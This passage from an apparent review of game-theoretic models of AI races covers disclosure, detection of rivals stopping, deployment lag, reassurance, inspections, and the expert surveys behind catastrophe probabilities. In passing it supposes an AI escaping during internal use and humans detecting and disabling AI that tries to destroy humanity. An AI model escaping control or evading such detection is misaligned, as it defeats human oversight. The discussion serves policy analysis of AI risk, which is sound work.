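| 20 | 88% | 89% | 4% |

Disclosure can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States that turn out to be far apart have little reason to cut corners on safety, because the laggard could hardly catch up by doing so, but states that turn out to be level have a strong reason to, especially if a small lead is likely to win. When Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the possible gaps, with *μ* at 1.44, they find that it is safer for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless *m* is above 6.

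Whether to publish capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, which can change as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and a large increase in funding followed. If AI followed the same course, disclosure would do the most good early on and the most harm near the end, when governments would probably want it most.

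Their other historical cases give the model weaker support. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an example of the danger of private information, since proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. According to the model, learning of such a wide gap should have slowed it down, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The case also concerns how many missiles each side built, whereas the model is about the precautions that states give up to be first with a new technology.

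### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, better information has almost the opposite effect. The paper models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster can occur while either firm is still advancing, and the danger usually grows with the technology.

At some point, the danger added by one more step outweighs the profit it brings a firm, even if its rival does not advance. Suppose both firms have reached that point and each can see immediately if the other stops. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue. Stopping is therefore safe, and neither firm goes further. Every equilibrium ends at or before this point.

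The risk of disaster can be very high even if there is a definite ceiling on how long firms will continue. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market while the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and rises steadily. If better technology didn't win a firm a larger share, both would stop after 1.0 time units, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. With moderate competition for shares, the ceiling rises to 3.5 time units. In one equilibrium, both firms continue until that point, and the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent.

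If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, even this limit can disappear. A firm that stops alone falls behind while its unaware rival keeps advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is constant at 1, so disaster ends an unrestricted race after one time unit on average. Relative to current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and never stopping is worth 1.18. If firms take more than 15 time units on average to detect a stop, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer the other to stop first and may delay stopping.

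A detection time of fifteen units is a very loose requirement when disaster usually comes within one. The requirement is loose because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time makes stopping worthwhile. A less dangerous technology would need quicker detection.

The two sets of results are compatible because the models give players different information and different chances to act on it. In the models of Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's teams, states learn how capable a rival is and then make a single choice of safety level. Neither can reassure the other by slowing down, because the other has no later chance to respond. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* know that they start level. They learn whether their rival has stopped, and can then stop too.

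An agreement between real developers would probably disclose both kinds of information, since evidence that a rival has stopped tends to show where it stopped. Disclosure is more likely to help if each side can still change course afterwards. The results also depend on the stop being permanent. *Racing to Ruin* acknowledges that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to restart could support a much earlier stop, or they could keep a race going beyond the ceiling.

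### How much secrecy pacing can survive

Firms often finish an AI model well before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this deployment lag to their game, in which firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Each new AI model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed period *L*. It becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms are pacing, so their deployed models advance as fast as safety work does, at speed *g*, where full speed is 1. If one firm secretly switches to full speed and its rival takes time *L* to find out, the firm gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because both are at top speed. A longer lag makes the lead larger and cheating more tempting.

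Take the values used for this model earlier: α = 2 and β = 1 for the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on profits, a discount rate *r* of 3, and *g* = 0.5. Let the hazard be a constant *λ* whenever the leading deployed model is above the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.4. Cheating is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + *λ*) − *e*^(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *λ*) − 1/(2 + *λ*)].

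If the hazard is 0.9, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*). With no lag, that is 0.345, less than the 0.4 from pacing. The value of cheating rises with *L* and reaches 0.4 when *L* is 0.61, so pacing can be sustained with any lag up to that length. If the hazard is 0.7, the limit is only 0.20.

The table converts these figures into months and annual chances of disaster. It assumes, as before, that both firms' profits would grow at 40 percent a year if both raced, which makes one unit of time two and a half years.

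| Hazard, *λ* | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 21% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.61 | 18 |
| 1.0 or more | 33% or more | no limit | no limit |

If firms believe the danger is 24 percent a year rather than 30, pacing can thus survive only a third as much secrecy. Few experts could tell those two probabilities apart. If the actual lag were a year, a firm that believed the higher figure would pace as long as its rival did, but a firm that believed the lower one would cheat. To rely on pacing, each firm would therefore have to know what the other had built and roughly how much danger the other believed there was.

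The limits also depend on patience. A discount rate of 3 per time unit is 120 percent a year, which is extreme even for an impatient firm. Halving it raises the longest lags to 1.41 time units (about 42 months) at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.47 (about 14 months) at a hazard of 0.7. The longest lag still falls by two thirds when the hazard drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, though how much outsiders can see of real laboratories is a separate question. In their model, hidden systems are also harmless until deployment. But an AI that escaped during internal use could cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed, and a firm that took this risk seriously would have less reason to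 cheat.

### A small chance that the rival always races

In the models so far, each player knows what its rival wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop this assumption. Two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows the other's preferences. Each almost certainly has Stag Hunt preferences, but there is a small chance that it prefers to arm whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain.

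The few players who always arm frighten some of the others into arming, which in turn frightens more players who would rather not arm. Suppose that in an AI race, 5 percent of possible governments always race. The other 95 percent want mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. This required trust is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent among them, and each government knows only its own.

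If 95 percent of governments want an agreement and the rest race, nobody can be more than 95 percent sure that the rival will hold back. Governments that need more trust than that will also race, which brings the share that race to 14.5 percent. Now nobody can be more than 85.5 percent sure, so more governments race, and the share rises to 33 percent and then to 67 percent. The chance that the rival will hold back is then only one third, which is less than any government requires. Everyone races, even though any two governments that met would very probably both want an agreement.

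This chain continues only if, at each step, some government requires more trust than it still has in its rival. If the same 95 percent of governments had required only 50 to 80 percent trust, all of them would tolerate a 5 percent chance of a hostile rival, and mutual restraint would survive. To predict the outcome, a modeller therefore needs to know how many governments demand near certainty, as well as how much trust the typical government requires.

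Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can help, even if the messages are nonbinding and don't directly affect payoffs. If the chance that a player will always arm is small enough, there is an equilibrium with communication in which an arms race is very unlikely. This is plausible because most of the players in the chain race out of fear and don't want to deceive each other. But talk can't reveal which governments intend to race, because they also benefit if their rivals hold back and so have good reason to promise peace.

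### When faster detection hurts

*Racing to Ruin* combines both kinds of uncertainty. Each firm detects a rival's stop only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. In a real race, such a rival might be rational but believe that the danger is small, which would make racing its dominant strategy.

Trust here means the probability that one side assigns to its rival being the kind that could stop. The paper's example values and an average detection delay of four time units produce three zones.

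- **Below 7 percent**, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping alone is too likely to go unanswered.
- **Between 7 and 30 percent**, firms that are able to stop may all do so at once, or may all race forever. Both are equilibria.
- **Above 30 percent**, a firm would rather stop first than face a rival that was very likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two firms able to stop will race forever. If trust is 50 percent, that chance is at most 19 percent.

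In the middle zone, faster detection can make stopping harder, because firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. The table shows what each option is worth to a firm whose trust is 8.3 percent. The column for an agreed date assumes that a rival that can stop does so on that date.

| Average detection delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
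|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, waiting for confirmation takes so long that a firm does better to stop on the agreed date. With a delay of 1, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to keep racing until it knows that the other has stopped. Neither gains by stopping first, so the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a delay of 0.5, a rival that is able to stop will follow quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. For this firm, delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 are harmful.

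Shortening the delay below 0.56 helps only a little at first. When the delay is 0.5 and trust is 8.3 percent, the paper's upper bound on the chance that two firms able to stop will race forever is still 90 percent. Raising trust to 15 percent lowers the bound to 24 percent. If trust is below about 5 percent, detection doesn't help, however fast it is.

These levels of trust are very low. A firm may stop even when it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival never will, whereas in the example of the fearful governments, a 5 percent chance of a hostile rival was enough to make cooperation collapse. Part of the difference comes from the payoffs, since stopping together is again worth more than eight times as much as racing. The rest comes from the types of rival that each model allows. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival either never stops or has the same preferences as the firm itself. There are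 no nervous rivals in between, so fear cannot spread from one type to the next. If real governments differ in how much trust they need, the paper's thresholds are probably too low.

### Promises about what happens after the race

A government may also wonder what its rival would do after winning. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to discourage other countries from attacking first. They use "restraint" to mean a promise not to use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival, rather than slower AI development.

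Their games have two players, states A and B. A is either moderate or aggressive, and only A knows which. A can send a costly signal of good intentions. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would lower each side's payoff by *c*. If B doesn't, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it raises an aggressive A's payoff by *V*_D, leaves a moderate A's payoff unchanged, and lowers B's payoff by *V*_B, which is more than *c*.

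Suppose that *c* is 30, *V*_D is 100 and *V*_B is 80. A could try to prove its good intentions by giving up something valuable now, a signal that political scientists call a sunk cost. A moderate A would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 130, because peace saves it 30 and lets it collect 100 later. An aggressive A would therefore make any sacrifice that a moderate A would, so B learns nothing from it. The same is true of sacrifices that A commits to make in later instalments whatever it does.

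With a signal that "ties hands", A faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A will keep its word, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. A deposit would work the same way if A lost it by exploiting its advantage and otherwise got it back.

It is hard to make the penalty for breaking the promise large enough. Other countries would by then be too weak to enforce it, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

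With these numbers, B prefers peace even without complete reassurance, as long as it puts the chance of being exploited below 30/80, or 37.5 percent. If B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that A will get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that A would then exploit it, the overall chance of being exploited is about 22 percent. Modest signals could matter if B's estimate were closer to the limit. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than the hardest case, in which B is sure that A will gain the advantage, so they think reassurance may be easier than it first appears.

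They also argue that if the probability of a moderate A turning aggressive, for example after an election, is above *c*/*V*_B, B will attack even after a reassuring signal, including one that ties A's hands. But this doesn't follow if the penalty is at least *V*_D, because a government that turned aggressive would still lose by breaking the promise. The argument does apply if B is relying on A's present good character, or if a later government might value dominance at more than the penalty. Changes of government are therefore a reason to prefer commitments that would bind an aggressive successor over evidence about the people now in office.

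### Inspections that reveal too much

A state could reassure its rivals most completely by making exploitation impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that can't or won't help to overthrow another state. As Patell and Guest explain, rivals would have to verify that the systems they can see are as described and that there are no others. To check the visible systems, inspectors might need access to a model's internal parameters, and they might have to repeat their checks because a developer can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing requests. To rule out hidden systems, they might have to account for most of the large computing facilities in the country.

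Inspection on this scale could also teach a rival how to build the systems. Patell and Guest note that verification is particularly difficult when developers want to keep their methods secret. An inspector who counts chips also learns where they are, which would help anyone planning sabotage. A complying developer may therefore refuse inspections, and its rival can't tell whether it is hiding a violation. Secrecy may reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they mention in a footnote that it can also prevent the trust an agreement depends on.

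The payoffs used earlier for the model of Abraham and colleagues can illustrate what a country might lose by allowing inspections. First place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and each country loses 20 if anyone races. Suppose one country has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, whether both race or both hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 84 to it and mutual racing 64. If inspections revealed so much to its rival that its chance fell to 50 percent, restraint would be worth only 60, and it would rather race. It would accept an agreement only if its chance of finishing first stayed at 55 percent or more, so an agreement could fail even if neither country intended to cheat.

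Technology might let a country prove compliance without revealing its secrets. Aarne and Petrie's tamper-resistant processors might do this, but Patell and Guest report that they may take several more years to develop. The processors would also provide no information about chips that a country had concealed.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) instead makes knowledge transfer part of the bargain. In its model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side gets something it would lose by leaving. When the rewards for being ahead are high, though, the pact can prevent a race only if the capability gap between the two is within a middle range, so they would need a fair idea of each other's capability before they could agree to it.

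## Where the probabilities come from

In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues call their 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing "empirically grounded" and cite two surveys of AI experts. They note that the median forecast of human extinction is often about 5 percent, but argue that experts consider other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, much more likely. Their evidence is that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in one survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that an older survey found a 31 percent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They do not explain how they derived the 15 percent from these figures.

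### The two surveys behind the 15 percent

The 31 percent comes from a survey reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist one day, and then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 13 percent to "on balance bad" and 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 31 percent is the sum of these two figures, but only the 18 percent is a forecast of catastrophe.

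Even the 18 percent depends heavily on who replied. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 24 percent on average, and people at a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 18. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave 6 percent, and a sample of the most cited authors in the field gave 8. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the two conferences, which accounted for 115 of the 170 replies. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, declined to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom stress that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not make well-founded predictions.

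The other survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is more recent and much larger. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues sent it to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) answered. Nearly all respondents were asked the first question in this table and one of the other three.

| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
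|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, answered 10 percent or more to these four questions. These shares come from the same answers as the medians of 5 and 10 percent, so they are not evidence that researchers think some milder catastrophe is more likely than extinction. Three of the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

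A better defence of the 15 percent is that it lies close to the means of the researchers' answers. A very worried minority pulls the means far above the medians. For the question about AI advances in general, the mean is 16 percent and the median is 5 percent. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, while someone who wants to know what a typical researcher believes should use the median.

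A biased sample can also distort the means more than the medians. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, responds to the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and the median was still 5 percent among those who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the median. But if a tenth of respondents gave answers 50 percentage points higher than everyone else, they would add five points to the mean and hardly move the median.

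The last row of the table shows a different problem. A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the broader category. Yet the researchers who received the narrower question gave higher answers, and the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps the mention of control made them think of a particular scenario.

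### Racing compared with restraint

The model requires a comparison between the danger if a racing state wins and the danger if a restrained one does. Even if the 15 percent were exactly what AI researchers believed, it would not provide that comparison, because the surveys asked about the future as a whole. A researcher's answer therefore combines the danger in a race, the danger under restraint and a guess about which will happen.

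A researcher who answers 15 percent and thinks a race is 80 percent likely might believe that racing carries a risk of about 19 percent and restraint none, which is roughly how the model represents the choice. The researcher would give the same answer if they put both risks at 15 percent, which would mean that racing adds no danger. They would also give it if they put the risk at 12 percent with racing and 27 percent with restraint, perhaps because they fear that only reckless developers would ignore a pause.

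Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, if all projects changed speed together. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. These answers don't measure the risk of racing, because optimism depends on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. But they give no reason to assume that researchers in general blame speed for the danger from AI.

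A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, comes closer to the comparison. Its 2025 white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describes a monthly survey of experts, including computer scientists and economists, and of the general public. The panel started with more than 300 experts, about 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

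| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This supports the direction of the effect in the race models. The eight-point difference by 2100 is not the effect of racing, because progress could be rapid without a race if the technology proved easy, or slow despite an all-out race. The slow scenario also has much weaker AI in 2030, whereas a mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model still ends in superintelligence.

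### How far the estimates spread

The panel is one of several recent attempts to measure opinion, and their results vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, using the 2023 question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment but adding in brackets that the advances were "unimpeded". Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. The added word may have shifted the question towards the danger of unrestrained development, which is what a race model needs. But the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and seen two more years of AI progress, so the comparison doesn't show how much the word mattered.

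Experts differ just as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. In the paper's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Grace ran the large survey of researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. Grace also mentions a larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 4 percent of those invited replied.

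Discussion does little to close the gaps between forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in which experts and superforecasters could win money for persuasive arguments. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 percent. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the Institute's research director, gives the figures for extinction by AI. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6 to 3 percent during the tournament and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, which left the experts' estimate about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*,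 conclude that neither group materially swayed the other.

The participating experts were also an unusual group. According to comments on the announcement, about 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, and 51 percent dropped out before the end.

In a follow-up, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, they understood one another's arguments but had barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. A modeller can't assume that evidence from the next few years will bring two governments' beliefs together.

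The groups gave closer estimates when asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which a one-shot matrix cannot represent.

### How the question changes the answer

The Institute also surveyed the public, and the format of the question changed the answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. It recruited several hundred college graduates online and asked them for probabilities as percentages. Their median was 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. The Institute then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all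 causes.

The second survey introduced both odds and the examples, so the result may not be due to odds alone, though people often describe it as a comparison of percentages with odds. A further test suggests that the examples mattered. When the researchers removed the least likely ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on offer. Karger says that these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. A commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested a cleaner experiment, in which one group would see unlikely events as percentages and the other would see likely events as odds.

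Examples can also raise an estimate and improve it. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but it shows why the lower answers about AI might be better than the higher ones. They might also just be biased differently, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions.

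When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Institute had not tried the experiment on experts. Grace doubts that it would change their answers much. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. These are reasonable arguments against an error of six orders of magnitude, but weaker ones against an error of a factor of three, which would be enough to turn several of the race models into a different game.

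The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. That difference would carry over into any model in which the length of the race affects the players' choices.

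Question writers can also misread the answers. In an early question, the Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and corrected the wording after a reader objected.

### From experts to governments

AI researchers and the public are both poor guides to what governments believe. In the panel's ninth wave, the median member of the public saw a 35 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. But superforecasters were the least worried of the three groups about extinction. A modeller who wants to use one of these groups as a proxy for a government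 would have to choose the group again for each kind of disaster.

People who work on national security may be a better guide. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology reports a survey of them that it conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. About 87 percent thought that AI could infer sensitive information from openly available or commercial data, but only 6 percent ranked this among the top three threats to national security. Convincing officials that AI can do something dangerous is evidently not enough to make them see it as a priority.

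Even when officials offer probabilities, their numbers can be hard to interpret. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then suggested about 15 percent, which is also Roussel and colleagues' figure for a dangerous race. Officials in the same government can also disagree. In 2011, President Obama's advisers reportedly gave estimates from 35 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular Pakistani town, even though the question had a definite answer and an intelligence agency was working on it.

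Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, *C*, is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had over 30,000 signatories, and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. They also cite polls in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it threatened humanity's future. Their examples from governments are an American executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes.

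This shows that more people were taking the danger seriously and that governments would spend some money and attention on it, but it is much weaker evidence about *C*, which is how bad a disaster would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Concern could rise because people think a disaster is more likely or because they think it would be worse. Only the second reason bears on *C*, since probability is a separate input in the model. Grace and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in their questions about how concerning various AI scenarios are.

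The value of winning can rise as well. If a government came to see a disaster as twice as bad, but a safe win as three times as valuable, *C* would fall by a third. News of more powerful AI might easily have both effects. Signing a declaration or founding an institute is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so a government could do both with a *C* well below the threshold for a pause. And a mutual pause requires a high enough *C* in both rival states, but most of the polls and institutions in the argument are American or British.

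### Whether one number makes sense

Roussel and colleagues end their footnote with a warning about uncertainty that cites Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025). Grossi goes further, arguing that nobody can give a specific probability of AI catastrophe, or even a range.

Grossi is responding to *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which describes four ways for humanity to survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried to. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

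Grossi shows that when one uses an even split to express ignorance, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Some methods of detecting dangerous AI would themselves rely on AI with safe goals, so they would be useless once the third safeguard had failed. If half of the possible methods rely on such AI, the chance that detection fails rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4 percent. The chance of catastrophe thus rises by half, not by roughly a third as Grossi states. Also excluding methods that depend on a ban raises it to 10.4 percent.

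There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one to the list, again with a 50 percent chance of failing, halves the original 6.25 percent to 3.1 percent. Adding four lowers it to 0.4 percent. Someone who knows only the list of safeguards could therefore arrive at 10.4 percent or 0.4 percent.

This is a strong argument against treating ignorance as a coin toss, but it does not quite rule out a range. Catastrophe requires all the known safeguards to fail, so it can't be more likely than their joint failure, and unknown ways of surviving can only lower the figure. Suppose racing becomes unattractive only when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. A government that was confident of an 8 percent chance that all four safeguards would fail could treat 8 percent as a ceiling, and it would not need a more exact estimate to decide whether racing was still attractive.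 However, it would be difficult to become confident of the 8 percent figure.

Grossi's other argument, which bears more directly on race models, is that a failed ban could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose an alarming accident leads governments to attempt a ban and cut research funding, but someone builds powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. People would then understand it less and have older tools for controlling it. A model that assigns restraint a fixed low risk, or none, leaves out this possibility.

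*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises another objection to the numbers. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and the essay argues that an AI catastrophe on this scale has no similar precedent. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal little about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to humanity's existence and found no single best method for producing such figures.

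Karger and Grace both make the usual reply that governments have to act on some view of the future, whether or not they write it down. They are right about this, but a choice to race implies only that a government is treating the danger as low enough for racing to be worthwhile, not that anyone in it has a probability in mind.

### Ranges, worst cases and regions

One alternative is to report two numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends measures called Belief and Plausibility. In their standard form, Belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and Plausibility is all the weight that doesn't count against it. If 5 percent of the weight supports a disaster, 60 percent supports safety and the other 35 percent supports neither, the Belief in a disaster is 5 percent and its Plausibility is 40 percent. The gap between them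 shows how much is unknown, which a single figure of, say, 15 percent would hide. But if the threshold for racing lies between 5 and 40 percent, a government can't use these numbers alone to decide what to do.

Rules for choosing under uncertainty are meant to fill that gap, but different rules can lead to different choices. Suppose developers A and B from the original Prisoner's Dilemma still value a safe win at 100, second place at 20 and a disaster at 0, and still face a 10 percent risk of disaster if both hold back. Now, however, they know only that the risk is between 10 and 60 percent if one races, and between 20 and 70 percent if both do.

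If B holds back, A gets 54 from restraint and anything from 40 to 90 from racing. A developer that compares the worst results will hold back, because 54 is more than 40. A developer that wants to limit its regret, meaning the most it could lose by choosing wrongly, will race, because it could lose 36 points by holding back and only 14 by racing.

Under the worst-case rule, A should race rather than hold back if it also assumes the worst about B. Holding back could then bring A as little as 8 points, if B races and the risk is 60 percent, while racing brings at least 18. Whether preparing for the worst supports restraint or racing therefore depends on whether someone fears the technology or the rival.

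A modeller can avoid choosing a rule by reporting every combination of beliefs for which a conclusion holds. For evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all race, a mutual pause is stable if the risk from racing, multiplied by *C* + 1, is at least 0.39. This threshold keeps the speed gained from racing at its original level and assumes, as they do, that pausing is safe. The next table treats each survey figure as if it were the risk from racing.

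| Source of the figure | Risk | *C* needed for a stable pause |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% | any |
| AI researchers on loss of control, mean | 19.4% | 1.0 |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% | 1.6 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, median | 10% | 2.9 |
| AI researchers on AI advances, median | 5% | 6.8 |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | 3% | 12 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 101 |
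| Public, after seeing unlikely events, median | 0.000003% | 12 million |

How much the choice of survey matters depends on *C*. If a government thinks a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a safe win would be good (*C* = 1,000), any risk above 0.04 percent supports a pause, and every figure except the last is above that. If *C* is 2, the risk has to be above 13 percent, and AI researchers are divided on whether it is. The surveys asked thousands of people how likely a disaster is, but not how bad it would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.

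## How people and AI models play race games

To predict a race, a game-theoretic model has to be right about players' beliefs and values and about how players act on them. Some researchers have tested how players act by giving people, and more recently AI models, a race with fixed payoffs and recording their choices. Others have given players a crisis with no payoff matrix and let them decide what mattered.

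### A race with money at stake

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online for a game in which each ran a technology company. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. Participants earned £2 for taking part and could win a bonus of £2 per 100 points.

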